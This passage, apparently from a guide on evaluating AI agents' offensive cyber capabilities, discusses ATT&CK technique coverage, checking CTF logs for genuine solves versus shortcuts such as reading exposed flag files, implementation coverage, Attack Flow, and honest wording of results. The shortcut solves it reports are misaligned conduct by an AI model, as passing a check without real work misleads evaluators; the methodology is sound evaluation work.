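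Counting only executed attacks lowered all scores by 17.4–22.6% and changed the models' ranking. The rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.60. With only six models, a few close scores could explain much of the change in ranking, but the drop in scores is large enough to affect a coverage figure. The strict rule also counts a puzzle solved by pure reasoning as a failure, even though solving it that way shows real skill. Evaluators should report those cases separately.

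Evaluators can't get the same result by searching the logs for suspicious commands. Milner and colleagues tried this and flagged 28.2% of the genuine attacks and 29.0% of the unsupported answers. The same command may be part of careful analysis in one run and a lucky look at an exposed file in another, so a reviewer has to see what came before it.

The logs also gave Milner and colleagues a count of how many different techniques the agents used:

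| Benchmark | Typical number of techniques per run | Runs that recovered a flag | Recovered flags that were genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 2.5 | 79% | 64% |
| Hack The Box | 5.5 | 87% | 81% |
| CTFTiny | 6.5 | 86% | 86% |
| Cybench | 9.0 | 36% | 62% |

They conclude that "technique breadth is not capability", because agents used the most techniques on Cybench and solved the fewest challenges there. But the table compares benchmarks, not models, and Cybench's challenges may be harder, so that agents try more things before giving up. Among the flags that agents recovered, genuine solutions involved slightly more techniques than shortcuts (5.2 against 4.3). The figures are a good reason not to reward a model for trying many techniques, but they don't show whether models that use more techniques are better or worse.

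Run logs record what an agent did, which may be much less than it can do. Milner and colleagues cite *CyBiasBench* (2026), which found across 630 sessions that each of five agents kept to a few of ten attack families, regardless of the prompt. An evaluator therefore needs to test any technique missing from the logs separately before reporting that the model can't perform it.

An evaluation can also miss new behaviour. When an action matches no known technique, CTF-ABACUS proposes a new label, which is a useful warning to look more closely. But Milner and colleagues add the label only after a person has checked it and matched it to an existing security standard. An evaluator looking for new attacks should keep the actions that match no standard, since those are the most interesting.

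Two people should label the same sample of logs and report how often they agree. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* similarly examines whether commercial security products that detect the same behaviour claim to cover the same techniques.

### Reliability and variety within a technique

For each technique, evaluators should report the number of successes and attempts, such as 7 out of 10, and how many different ways the model succeeded. Security teams have begun to measure this kind of variety in their own defences. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) describes one such measure, implementation coverage, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense developed with several companies.

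An implementation is a distinct way of carrying out a technique. For instance, an attacker can set up a scheduled task on Windows by typing a command, using PowerShell or editing the Registry directly. If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules can detect two of them, the technique's implementation coverage is 2/8, though an ordinary coverage chart would simply mark it as covered.

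The same fraction would work for an attacking model. Suppose one model succeeds at a technique in nine attempts out of ten, always by the same method, while another succeeds in six out of ten but uses five of the eight known methods. The technique counts as covered for both. If a defender blocks the method the first model uses, that model may have nothing left to try, while the second still has four others. Variety is therefore a plausible predictor of recovery rate, the share of blocked runs that go on to succeed, but only a test that blocks a method can confirm this.

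Implementation coverage still counts only known methods. The Center built its list from ATT&CK and Atomic Red Team, a public library of small attack tests. If a model found a ninth way to create the scheduled task, the discovery would not count toward the fraction, even though it might be the most important result of the test. Evaluators should list such cases separately and have an expert check them. They would also need their own software, because Feffer's calculator reads detection rules, not logs of AI runs.

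### Recording the order of an attack

Success rates and implementation coverage don't show how a model connected its steps. The Center's Attack Flow, a language and drawing tool, can record this by representing an attack as a chain of actions, with the conditions and decisions that link them. Cunningham and Robbins point out in *Attack Flow* (2026) that a list of techniques doesn't show what enabled the next step or where a defender could have interrupted the sequence.

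An evaluator could draw a flow for each important run. Two models that used the same techniques might have very different flows, one a straight line and the other full of dead ends and detours. The branches that follow when a run hits a defence show how the model adapted. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense also suggests that red teams use flows to plan tests around realistic sequences, and AI testers could plan their multi-step tasks the same way.

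Version 4 of Attack Flow, released in July 2026, can draft a flow from a written report. It also includes a machine-learning model, the Technique Inference Engine, that suggests techniques likely to occur alongside those already in the flow. The suggestions help investigators who have only part of the evidence, but they could mislead someone looking for novelty, because the engine was trained on reports of past attacks and will tend to fill gaps with familiar techniques. Evaluators of AI models normally have the complete log, so they can leave the suggestions out. They might also ask an expert to examine sequences that the engine scores as unlikely.

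A flow describes one run, so it doesn't show how often the model would repeat the sequence. It also can't show that the sequence is new, because that requires a search of earlier reports.

### Putting the results together

The coverage count should appear next to the results of open-ended tests, so that nobody reads it alone. A summary might look like this, with invented figures:

| What the evaluators report | Result |
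|---|---|
| Catalogue | ATT&CK version 20, enterprise techniques, 227 listed |
| Techniques the range could support | 120 |
| Techniques tested | 90 |
| Performed at least once in ten attempts, confirmed from logs | 60 |
| Performed in at least eight of ten attempts | 35 |
| Known ways performed, for 12 techniques with eight ways each | 40 of 96 |
| Logged actions that matched no entry | 4, under expert review |
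| Blocked runs that recovered | 12 of 40 |
| Open-ended runs that reached the goal | 2 of 20, across five networks |

The coverage rows show evaluators that they left out 30 techniques their range could support, and the evaluators can then check whether any of them are important, such as moving between machines. Defenders can use the list of 60 techniques to decide which known behaviour to prepare for, starting with the 35 that the model performs reliably. If the model can carry out a technique in six ways and a company's rules detect only two, the company knows which four to work on.

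The wording around the figures matters because companies use test results to decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level. Meta's rules, as Jackson and colleagues summarise them, include the automated takeover of a fully patched company network. Meta associates this with the ability to reliably complete complex capture-the-flag challenges at a professional's level. A report that a model has that ability is a serious warning, but the takeover would need a separate test.

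These pairs of sentences use the invented results above. Each sentence on the left claims more than coverage can support:

| Overclaims from coverage | Supported by the tests |
|---|---|
| "The model covers only 26% of ATT&CK, so it is unlikely to produce new kinds of attack." | "The model performed 60 of the 90 techniques we tested. This count does not measure its ability to produce new kinds of attack." |
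| "The model performed techniques from all 15 tactics, so it can run a complete attack." | "The model performed at least one technique from each of the 15 tactics in separate tests. It reached the goal in 2 of 20 open-ended runs." |
| "Coverage has not risen since the last model, so the risk has not increased." | "Both models performed the same 60 techniques. We compare their speed, cost and open-ended results separately." |
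| "Defenders who prepare for these 60 techniques will be protected from the model." | "Defenders should expect the model to use these 60 techniques, and it may also use others that we did not test." |
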